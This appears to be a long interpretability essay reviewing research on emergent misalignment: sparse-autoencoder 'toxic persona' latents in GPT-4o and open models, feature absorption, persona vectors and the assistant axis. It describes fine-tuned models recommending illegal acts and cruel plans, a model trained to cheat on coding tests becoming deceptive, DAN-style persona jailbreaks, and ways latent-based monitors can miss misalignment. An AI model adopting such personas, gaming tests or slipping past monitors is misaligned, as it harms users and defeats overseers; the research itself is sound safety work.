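The change in #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly a result of how Wang and colleagues ranked the latents, which they did using nine of the misaligned models. Their tests on other models are more informative. When they mixed good and bad training data, #10 rose noticeably at 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. The latent also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat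 on coding tests, which scored 0% for misalignment too but had become more deceptive in other ways.

However, latent #10 was barely active in some models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though the grader marked answers from these models as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the models had become incoherent. When they limited how incoherent a model could be, less than 1% of its answers counted as misaligned.

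### The other nine latents

OpenAI's summary describes a single misaligned persona, but nine other latents also passed the screen. The table lists all ten, from the strongest effect to the weakest. The last column gives each latent's rank in a second search, in which Wang and colleagues measured the increase on the bad training examples instead of the 44 test prompts.

| Latent | What it responds to | Rank on training examples |
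|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic bad advice | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fan fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement in fiction | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing reviews | 316 |
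| #573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

The top four latents are the ones Wang and colleagues interpret as personas. All four rank in the top 100 of 2.1 million latents in the second search, so an auditor could have found them by reading down the list without knowing how the model would misbehave.

The latents also have different effects. Steering with #10 makes the model recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with #31 does. Obviously wrong advice raises #31 and #55, and models trained on it give more absurd answers, as do models steered with #55. Subtly wrong advice raises #249, the latent for understatement. We would not expect these differences if all ten latents simply produced the same general "badness".

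But no fine-tuned model misbehaved in the same pattern as a model steered with any one latent. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour, and suggest that understanding this may require studying the circuits connecting them. The latents' decoder vectors are also more similar to each other than randomly chosen ones are, especially those for sarcasm, although no two are the same.

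The persona selection model can accommodate several latents. A person who gives terrible advice may be malicious or joking, so training on the advice should make both characters more likely. The latents for first-person narrative and miscellaneous fiction are harder to see as characters, but they may affect misalignment by moving the model away from its usual role and towards storytelling.

### The latents that fall

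If training on bad advice replaces one character with another, the old character should become less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour used the same SAE to find the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most, then added each one back to the misaligned models at a strength of 0.4.

Restoring several of these latents made the models behave well again. The most effective was #-1, so numbered because it had fallen furthest. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other latents that reduced misalignment increased incoherence.

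Dupré la Tour calls #-1 the "assistant persona" latent. In web text, it is most active on instructional writing like that in consumer guides, which reminds him of ChatGPT's default tone. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, where it is also the most active latent in the dictionary. It is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on "you" in the user's message. Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it makes them more whimsical.

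The rising and falling latents have asymmetric effects. Adding the toxic persona latent causes misalignment, and subtracting it reduces misalignment. Adding an assistant latent also reduces misalignment, but subtracting many of these latents causes little misalignment. Dupré la Tour concludes that the toxic latents drive misalignment while the assistant latents protect against it. This asymmetry makes sense if the latents stand for characters, because the character that replaces a helpful assistant need not be a villain. If the model had only a single scale from good to evil, subtracting the good end should have caused about as much misalignment as adding the bad end.

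The rest of the list fits the persona reading less well. Seven of the ten best protective latents concern answers, advice or explanations, which fits an assistant persona. The other three respond to grief-filled news, quotes in official announcements, and legal and financial documents, which are serious in tone but don't resemble a helpful assistant. Some protective latents may therefore work by pushing the model towards formal writing, where jokes and villainous talk are out of place.

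### Searches in open-weight models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outside researchers have repeated the search in models they can download. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They began independently of OpenAI and used a slightly different method. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and compared its average activations on the last token before its reply with those of the original model. The difference between the two averages is a vector that describes what the training changed. Out of 131,072 latents, they took the 200 whose decoder vectors were most similar to it.

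The latents found in Llama include an "evil persona" latent that is most active on DAN prompts asking for an evil character. Another is active on "AntiGPT" prompts, which ask the model to do the opposite of what it normally would, and on opposites in general. The latents found in Qwen include one for fictional villains such as Sauron. Ablating ten chosen latents in each model at a single layer significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, and the answers stayed coherent. This suggests that the latents were already contributing to the misalignment.

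They also repeated the fine-tuning from three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same every time, including all ten they had chosen. In Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of the ten. So fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises much the same latents on each run, at least when the SAE stays the same.

In Llama, the ten latents also became more active after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though by a smaller amount, which puzzled the researchers. They suggest, with very little confidence, that the original chat model strongly suppresses these latents and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression.

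To avoid this problem, Vetter and colleagues compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject, so that changes common to both would cancel out. They tested four models in medicine, law and security. For each model and subject, they read descriptions of what activates the 200 latents that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Most of these latents had nothing to do with alignment, so they picked about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation, to use for steering. The table shows how many of these caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model, and compares the highest misalignment rates from steering and from fine-tuning.

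| Model | Latents tested | Caused misalignment | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

The 62% comes from a latent in Gemma 3 that, much like OpenAI's latent #10, activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. With this latent added, the model calls itself a harmful assistant and proposes cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they are hypothetical. In Gemma 2, the three strongest latents produce different characters. One declares that everyone should worship it, another lays down rules for how men and women should behave, and the third calls for mass mobilisation. Randomly chosen latents from the same pool almost never had such effects.

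Protective latents also appeared in Llama and Gemma 2. In Llama, adding a latent for claims about being an assistant cut misalignment in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Gemma 2, adding one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also reports that a persona direction causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. Similar results from different model families make it unlikely that the toxic persona is peculiar to GPT-4o.

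Two of Vetter and colleagues' results fit poorly with the simplest version of this view. How much a latent rose during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused when they steered with it. Subtracting the strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 from misaligned models also did not reliably reduce misalignment. So a latent that can cause misalignment through steering is not always responsible for the misalignment in a given model. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches what is causing that model's misalignment.

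### Tracing the features to web documents

If models learn personas from pre-training text, that text should contain such characters. Vetter and colleagues looked for them in one million web documents spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 latents that caused misalignment, they ranked the documents by the latent's average activation. Many of the top documents were descriptions of dark fictional characters, often from fan pages, or of people who control and dominate others. The top documents for the sarcasm latents covered many topics but shared a mocking tone.

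They then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its latents. This increased the latent's activation for 21 of the 23 latents, as it should if the documents really contain what the latent represents. But it did not make the models coherently misaligned, and cleaning up the documents and presenting them as answers to questions made little difference. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

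Vetter and colleagues got a larger effect with synthetic data. They had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and fine-tuning on 1,000 of these made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0%, so the content matters, but so does the format or the style of the model that wrote it. One explanation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing villain to the assistant's role rather than teaching the model a new one. That would explain why the synthetic data worked better, since it shows an assistant answering questions like a villain, which a web page about a villain does not.

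This explanation fits the persona view, but the tracing cannot show where the latents came from. The companies have not published these models' training data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open collection as a stand-in. A document can also activate a latent without having helped create it. Testing whether it helped would require adding or removing such documents during pre-training, which the researchers could not afford.

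### What the searches leave open

These results are strong evidence that some directions in these models affect how villainous the output is, and that fine-tuning on bad advice moves the models along them. They are weaker evidence that each direction is a unit.

Wang and colleagues kept ten of 2.1 million latents because steering with them caused misalignment. A blend of several units could also pass this screen, as the villain vector in the earlier two-number model would. Because the latents were chosen for their success at steering, that success can't also show that they are units.

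The chosen latents also cover only part of what fine-tuning changes. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the overall change and the closest of Arditi and Chen's ten latents was 0.134. That is more than eight times the typical value for a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the match is not due to chance. But less than 2% of the change (the square of 0.134) lies along that latent. If the ten latents were all at right angles to each other, together they would account for about 11%. The rest may include harmless effects of learning to talk about medicine, but it is large enough to also include parts of the persona that these latents miss.

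*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation of why the latents rise in emergent misalignment. It finds that the features active on harmful training data point in directions similar to those of toxic features, so strengthening the former also strengthens the latter. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing the examples a language model judged harmful. On this account the features are real, but the model doesn't need to infer what sort of character would give the training answers.

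*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* questions whether misaligned models are playing a character. It compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with base models told to play toxic characters. The role-playing models gave structured patterns of ratings, while the fine-tuned models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale. If fine-tuning only strengthened a villainous character the model could already play, the two sets of ratings should be more alike.

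Finally, each team could find only the latents in the dictionary it searched. Arditi and Chen's dictionaries had a sixteenth as many latents as OpenAI's and were trained on the chat models with a mixture of web text and chats. When they retrained their Llama SAE on web text alone, they found substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment, though they consider this result preliminary. Vetter and colleagues used ready-made SAEs, and those for Llama and Qwen were Arditi and Chen's own. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four Llama latents that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment. This shows that two ways of searching the same dictionary find similar latents, but a different dictionary for the same model might have divided the villain personas differently.

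## The case that the dictionary decides where one feature ends

An SAE's training loss rewards short descriptions, whether or not they match the model's own divisions. On the strongest version of this view, GPT-4o holds information about toxic characters, but the boundary of latent #10 reflects the dictionary size and sparsity that OpenAI chose. With other settings, the same activations could have produced a broader latent, several narrower ones, or latents that only partly overlap it.

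The sparsity penalty can move a boundary on its own. Suppose a passage contains $k$ kinds of villain at once. The direction for each kind is a shared villain direction plus a small vector of its own, with length $\alpha$, and these small vectors are perpendicular to each other. The analyst charges a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. A single latent for the shared direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. Separate latents for the $k$ kinds leave no error but cost $\lambda k$. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

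$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived this boundary and found that it predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings they tested. With two kinds of villain and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at 0.5. If the analyst sets $\lambda$ to 0.6, one villain latent gives a lower loss than two, but at 0.4 two give the lower loss, even though the model is the same.

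### Feature splitting and SAE stitching

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small model and found that the boundaries between features changed with dictionary size. A small dictionary had one latent that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. They called this "feature splitting". Templeton and colleagues later found a different effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked entirely.

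A larger dictionary might therefore describe the same things in finer detail, or describe new things. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, devised a way to tell these possibilities apart. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two ready-made SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each GPT-2 dictionary had an average of between 35 and 44 latents active per token. Since the largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, its average latent is active about a hundredth as often.

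Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this kind of latent a "reconstruction latent", and it should be added to the smaller SAE only if the latents it duplicates are removed.

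Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified latents by their decoder vectors. They counted a GPT-2 latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had similarities of about 0.3. The researchers then expanded the 768-latent dictionary step by step into one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and swapping groups of replacements. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

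The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the replacements are a bigger problem for persona features. Some replacements resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, whereas each should resemble only one if the larger dictionary just divided latents into finer ones.

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A model represents three colours and three shapes, and a small dictionary has one latent for each, so a blue square activates two of its six latents. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no latent for "blue". Its nine latents are all easy to interpret, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect that the model handles colour and shape separately.

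### What is inside an "Einstein" latent

Leask and colleagues also broke individual latents into parts. They took the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary and trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild each vector from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents". Each latent uses about four meta-latents on average.

*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a 2024 post by members of the same team, breaks a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents, including ones for science (with a weight of 0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German things (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words that start with a capital E (0.19). Einstein is always a scientist and always German, so the sparsest description puts those directions inside the Einstein latent instead of activating separate latents for them.

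Descriptions of a latent's meta-latents are often enough to identify the latent. Given only those descriptions, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One combination of meta-latents also made GPT-2 favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while keeping the city in Japan. A latent for Tokyo therefore seems to combine facts that researchers can change separately.

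But the meta-latents are not the model's basic units either. They account for only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, and they closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. According to the post, it would not be surprising if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of a normal SAE of the same width. So GPT-2's activity has at least two readable descriptions, one with an Einstein latent and one without, and being readable doesn't make either of them the description the model uses.

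### Absorption

Splitting produces clean pieces, but a dictionary can also learn a latent that looks general and has gaps. Suppose a model represents "villain" and "war criminal" as perpendicular unit vectors $v$ and $w$, and every war criminal in the training text is also a villain. The activation is then $v$ for a passage about an ordinary villain and $v + w$ for a passage about a war criminal.

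The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. On the war criminal passage both are active with value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. Another dictionary keeps the villain latent but replaces the war criminal latent with a merged one, whose decoder vector is $(v + w)/\sqrt{2}$. A value of $\sqrt{2}$ on this latent gives

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{v + w}{\sqrt{2}} = v + w$$

This is a perfect reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41.

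| Passage | Activation | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary villain | $v$ | Villain = 1, penalty 1 | Villain = 1, penalty 1 |
| War criminal | $v + w$ | Villain = 1, war criminal = 1, penalty 2 | Villain = 0, merged = 1.41, penalty 1.41 |

The dictionary with the lower penalty works only if the villain latent is inactive on war criminals. An encoder row of $v - w$ achieves this, because it gives 1 on the first passage and $1 - 1 = 0$ on the second. Training can reach this dictionary gradually, because every small step lowers the loss. If the war criminal latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the villain direction, the penalty on the second passage is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which is 2 at the start, 1.62 halfway and 1.41 at the end.

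*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption and proved a version of the result. The penalty in its proof does not depend on the length of the decoder vector, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

The SAE for GPT-4o used TopK, which has no such penalty, but absorption can still reduce the error because leaving the villain latent inactive frees one of the 64 places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a toy SAE that used a variant of TopK. They also found a weaker form when the narrow feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, as "war criminal" might in a dry report on a tribunal. The general latent had a value of 1.00 when its feature appeared alone and 0.67 when the narrow one was also present.

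To look for absorption in real models, the researchers needed a general feature with a known right answer, so they chose the first letter of a word. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. To recognise each first letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations directly as input, and compared it with the latents.

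One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

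Ablating the "short" latent made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S. Ablating it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "S" direction from the latent. So the model was using the "S" information, which the dictionary had included in the "short" latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard dictionary on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active per token. That dictionary also spread each first letter over three latents on average.

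### Ten characters, one character or mixtures

Absorption gives a reason to doubt that the ten misaligned-persona latents represent ten different characters. Each unit of the merged war criminal latent adds about 0.71 units of the villain direction to the model's activations, so steering with it could cause misalignment even if the "war criminal" part did nothing. Ten latents could all pass a steering test this way by sharing one direction. Their decoder vectors are unusually similar, which fits this explanation, though ten related characters might also have similar vectors.

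The labels suggest that some latents are mixtures. Three of the four strongest respond to sarcasm, one in bad advice, one in reported speech and one in fiction. Fiction also appears in the labels of three weaker latents. The latents seem to combine manner and type of text in the same way that the grid combines colours and shapes. If so, GPT-4o may have one sarcastic manner that the dictionary divided by genre.

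Latent #10 looks more like a single broad character. It covers characters as different as a fighter pilot and a man selling seduction advice. The dictionary has 2.1 million entries, more than enough to separate the two, so their sharing a latent is mild evidence that GPT-4o represents them similarly. The latent may still fail to activate in some cases where the character is present. Its good performance on persona jailbreaks limits how large such gaps can be for prompts of that kind, but there could be others in stories or news reports.

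Steering with latent #31 makes GPT-4o less accurate, while steering with #10 doesn't. This could be because the latents represent separate characters, or because they share a villainous direction and differ in whatever else the dictionary merged into them.

These readings predict different results for dictionaries of other sizes. If the dictionary sets the boundaries, one with 30 million latents should split #10 into narrower latents for war criminals, abusive partners and so on, or keep a general latent that misses more of these cases. One with 100,000 should merge the sarcasm latents, and perhaps combine them with #10. If #10 is a unit of the model, a latent active on the same texts should appear at both sizes.

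Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Wang and colleagues searched a single dictionary, and outside researchers cannot train another without GPT-4o's weights. The team found that one misaligned model is enough to identify the most relevant latents, so their list does not depend on averaging over nine models. But they compared the fine-tuned models through the same SAE, and the results would agree just as closely if that SAE's boundaries between features were arbitrary.

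### Whether splitting follows a real hierarchy

A feature's boundaries need not be arbitrary just because a larger dictionary splits it. Biologists divide a genus into species without concluding that the genus was a mistake. "Villain" and "war criminal" could both be features of the model, and a small dictionary may have room for only the first.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* develops this reply into a theory. It assumes that a model's activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and proves that larger SAEs, at a suitable sparsity, should recover more of that list, starting with the most common features. Many latents in a small dictionary should then also appear in every larger one. General latents that disappear as a dictionary grows should return once it is large enough for both the general feature and the specific ones.

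Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. They also found that a general latent for words starting with "a" disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% to 39% of them, because narrower latents fired on the rest instead. With 131,072, a general "a" latent fired on at least 93%, and the narrower latents were still there.

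The general latent's return is the strongest evidence against the view that feature boundaries depend only on the dictionary, because that view does not explain why it returns.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because it counts two decoder vectors as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The merged war criminal latent has a similarity of 0.71 to the plain villain direction, so a latent could absorb a whole second feature and still count as the same. Matching latents by the texts that activate them guards against this better, and gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

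The sparsity setting also mattered. The temporary loss of the "a" latent did not occur when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per text as the largest. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. On their account, the model has a privileged set of features, but an analyst finds it only with a suitable sparsity, and nobody knows in advance which sparsity suits GPT-4o. The theory also has not been tested on residual streams, where the persona latents are, though the researchers call this a natural next step.

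A real hierarchy may also have levels that no dictionary can represent cleanly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a group of ReLU latents can isolate a set of examples only if no other example lies within the smallest convex region containing that set. If ordinary villains are scattered among war criminals in the model's activation space, adding latents will never isolate the war criminals.

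### Nested dictionaries

If absorption comes from the training loss, a different loss might prevent it. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE for this purpose. Its dictionary contains smaller dictionaries, and training requires each of them to reconstruct the activations by itself. For Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations alone, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536.

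In the villain example, suppose the villain latent is in the smallest dictionary and the war criminal latent is only in a larger one. On a war criminal passage, $v + w$, the smallest dictionary has an error of 2 if the villain latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. Leaving the villain latent inactive now increases the error, so training keeps it active.

The design worked well on first letters. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and each letter needed one latent on average instead of three. The nested SAE explained slightly less of the variation in the activations than the standard one, 70% compared with 72%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on synthetic data whose true features are known, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best of the five designs tested, despite poor reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues,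 2026) builds pairs of general and specific latents into the training and reports finding such pairs much better than existing SAEs do.

These results show that absorption is a fault of the standard loss and that researchers can largely fix it, but not which level of generality the model uses. Bussmann and colleagues chose the five nested sizes, and that choice influences which features count as general. They could check the result for first letters against a probe, but nobody knows whether the right general category for personas is "villain", "bad adviser" or "anyone who isn't the assistant".

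### Whether usefulness is enough

Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They still think SAEs may be useful tools, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. The post on meta-SAEs compares this to how scientists describe the same matter as atoms, molecules, cells or organisms, depending on the problem.

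This is a good answer for some purposes. Someone who wants to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave better can subtract latent #10 and check whether its behavior improves. The result is the same whether #10 is one character or a mixture of three.

I find the answer less convincing for monitoring. An analyst who watches #10 for early signs of misalignment relies on it to activate in untested cases. Absorption produces exceptions that are hard to predict from the label, as "short" was for the letter S. A latent can therefore be accurate on every known example and still fail to activate on a new kind of villain because a narrower latent activates instead. Watching many related latents would reduce this risk, but the analyst would first have to identify them.

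### A test for a privileged level

Researchers could test whether one level of generality is privileged in an open-weight model such as Gemma 2. They would fine-tune the model on bad advice until it became misaligned, then collect texts about many kinds of villain and label each text by kind. They would train dictionaries of perhaps eight sizes, each at several sparsities and with more than one random seed.

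The next step is to follow a villain latent from one dictionary to the next, but looking only for its single best match would be misleading. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a latent splits cleanly into four, each taking a quarter of its activity (measured by squared activation), each new latent has a similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ to the original. All four would fail a threshold of 0.7, although together they cover the original completely. The paper's method instead calculates what share of a latent's activity goes to each latent in the other dictionary. The paper also proves that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active on the same text, so the test should compare activations as well as directions.

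If "villain" is a privileged level, a latent that covers all kinds of villain should appear over a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsities, alongside narrower latents in the larger dictionaries. If the dictionary sets the level, the broadest villain latent should cover fewer kinds as the dictionary grows, and the kinds it misses should change with the sparsity.

A stable villain latent could still reflect only how often villains appear together in text, so the researchers would need to repeat the "short" experiment on the misaligned model. They would ablate each narrower latent once whole and once after removing the shared villain direction from it. If misalignment falls only when the whole latents are ablated, the model is relying on the general villain. If ablating what remains of the war criminal latent also reduces misalignment, mainly in answers about war, the model is using the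 narrower character too, and neither level is privileged.

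## The case that the real unit is a subspace

If no single latent is the unit, it matters less how a dictionary divides villains among its latents. In the strongest version of this view, a model has a small space of directions along which characters differ, and each character is a position in that space. SAE latents are one of many sets of coordinates for that space.

In the earlier two-number model, the token was a villain speaking under one dictionary and hostile fictional dialogue under another. On the subspace view, both describe the same position, and neither is more correct.

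If researchers remove the whole space, the choice of coordinates makes no difference. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the space. Removing the space from an activation $h$ gives

$$h - UU^\top h$$

Rotating the coordinates replaces $U$ with $UR$, where $R$ is a rotation. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity, $(UR)(UR)^\top = UU^\top$, so the result is unchanged.

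This view explains why the decoder vectors of OpenAI's ten misalignment latents are unusually similar, and why SAEs trained from different seeds can find the same region but divide it differently. It is also compatible with recognisable characters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggests that a persona is a stable region of the space, so "villain" could be a real category without having its own direction.

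### Persona vectors

Researchers can find directions for character traits without training an SAE. Beckmann and Butlin describe how Chen and colleagues did so in 2025. They prompted a model to show a trait, prompted it to suppress the trait, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{show}} - \bar{h}_{\text{suppress}}$$

*Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models* calls the result a persona vector. It reports vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and later for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

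This method has no dictionary size or sparsity penalty to set, but the analyst still chooses the trait and writes the prompts. The subtraction also always returns one direction, even if the model uses ten for that trait.

Persona vectors predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and steering with them can strengthen or weaken the trait. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes some limits that Chen and colleagues report. When they used the vectors to monitor a model, the correlations came mostly from differences between prompt types, and shrank once they controlled for prompt type. The negative traits also tended to move together. That could be because the traits share a subspace, or because prompts for evil and impoliteness both evoke an unpleasant character.

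Failed attempts to block a trait are better evidence for a subspace. Chen and colleagues tried to stop a model from acquiring a trait by penalising movement along its persona vector during training, but the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf cites a similar result by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), who penalised SAE latents linked to misalignment. The misalignment returned on the second pass through the training data. If one direction or a few latents were the whole unit, blocking them should have worked better.

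A persona vector can also be written as a mixture of SAE latents. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) does this for personality traits in a DeepSeek model, ranking the latents that promote each trait and those that suppress it. But converting one description into the other does not show which, if either, the model uses.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started with characters rather than a trait. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard, a ghost and a hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. They then averaged the middle-layer activations over the successful responses to get a vector for each role.

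They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main differences between these vectors. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Beckmann and Butlin report that the first few of these directions, called principal components, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles: 4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, although each model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

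The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along it is very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant is almost at one end of this component but nearer the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "assistant axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

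Position on this axis affects behaviour. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or a life history. When Lu and colleagues kept activations in Qwen and Llama from falling below a typical value on the axis, harmful responses to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no reduction in the models' scores on tests of ability.

The later components are less consistent across models. The second runs from collective characters to individual ones in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma. Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to those of the other two models. If models share a persona space, most of the evidence so far is for its first dimension.

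Even that dimension partly reflects the study's design. Lu and colleagues kept separate vectors for full and partial role-playing, so one role could contribute both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. The 275 roles produced between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model, so at least 102 roles contributed two vectors in each model. A response counted as partial if the model still identified itself as an AI. The data therefore included many pairs of vectors that differed mainly in how far the model had left its usual persona, and PCA was likely to find that difference.

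The assistant axis comes partly from pretraining, though. When Lu and colleagues passed the same responses through Gemma's base model, they found nearly identical components. Steering base models towards the assistant end of the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training builds the assistant from characters learned in pretraining.

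### One direction in several misaligned models

The best case for a single misalignment direction comes from a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice and used mean differences to find a misalignment direction in each. According to Nadaf, the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models with different training reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

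Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the similarity extends to the components that produce such directions. They studied three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each version's attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how far each head pushed the original model towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. When they replaced the outputs of a version's top five heads with those of the original model, misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. They used only nine prompts for this test, and they warn that the directions may also reflect the content or style of the answers.

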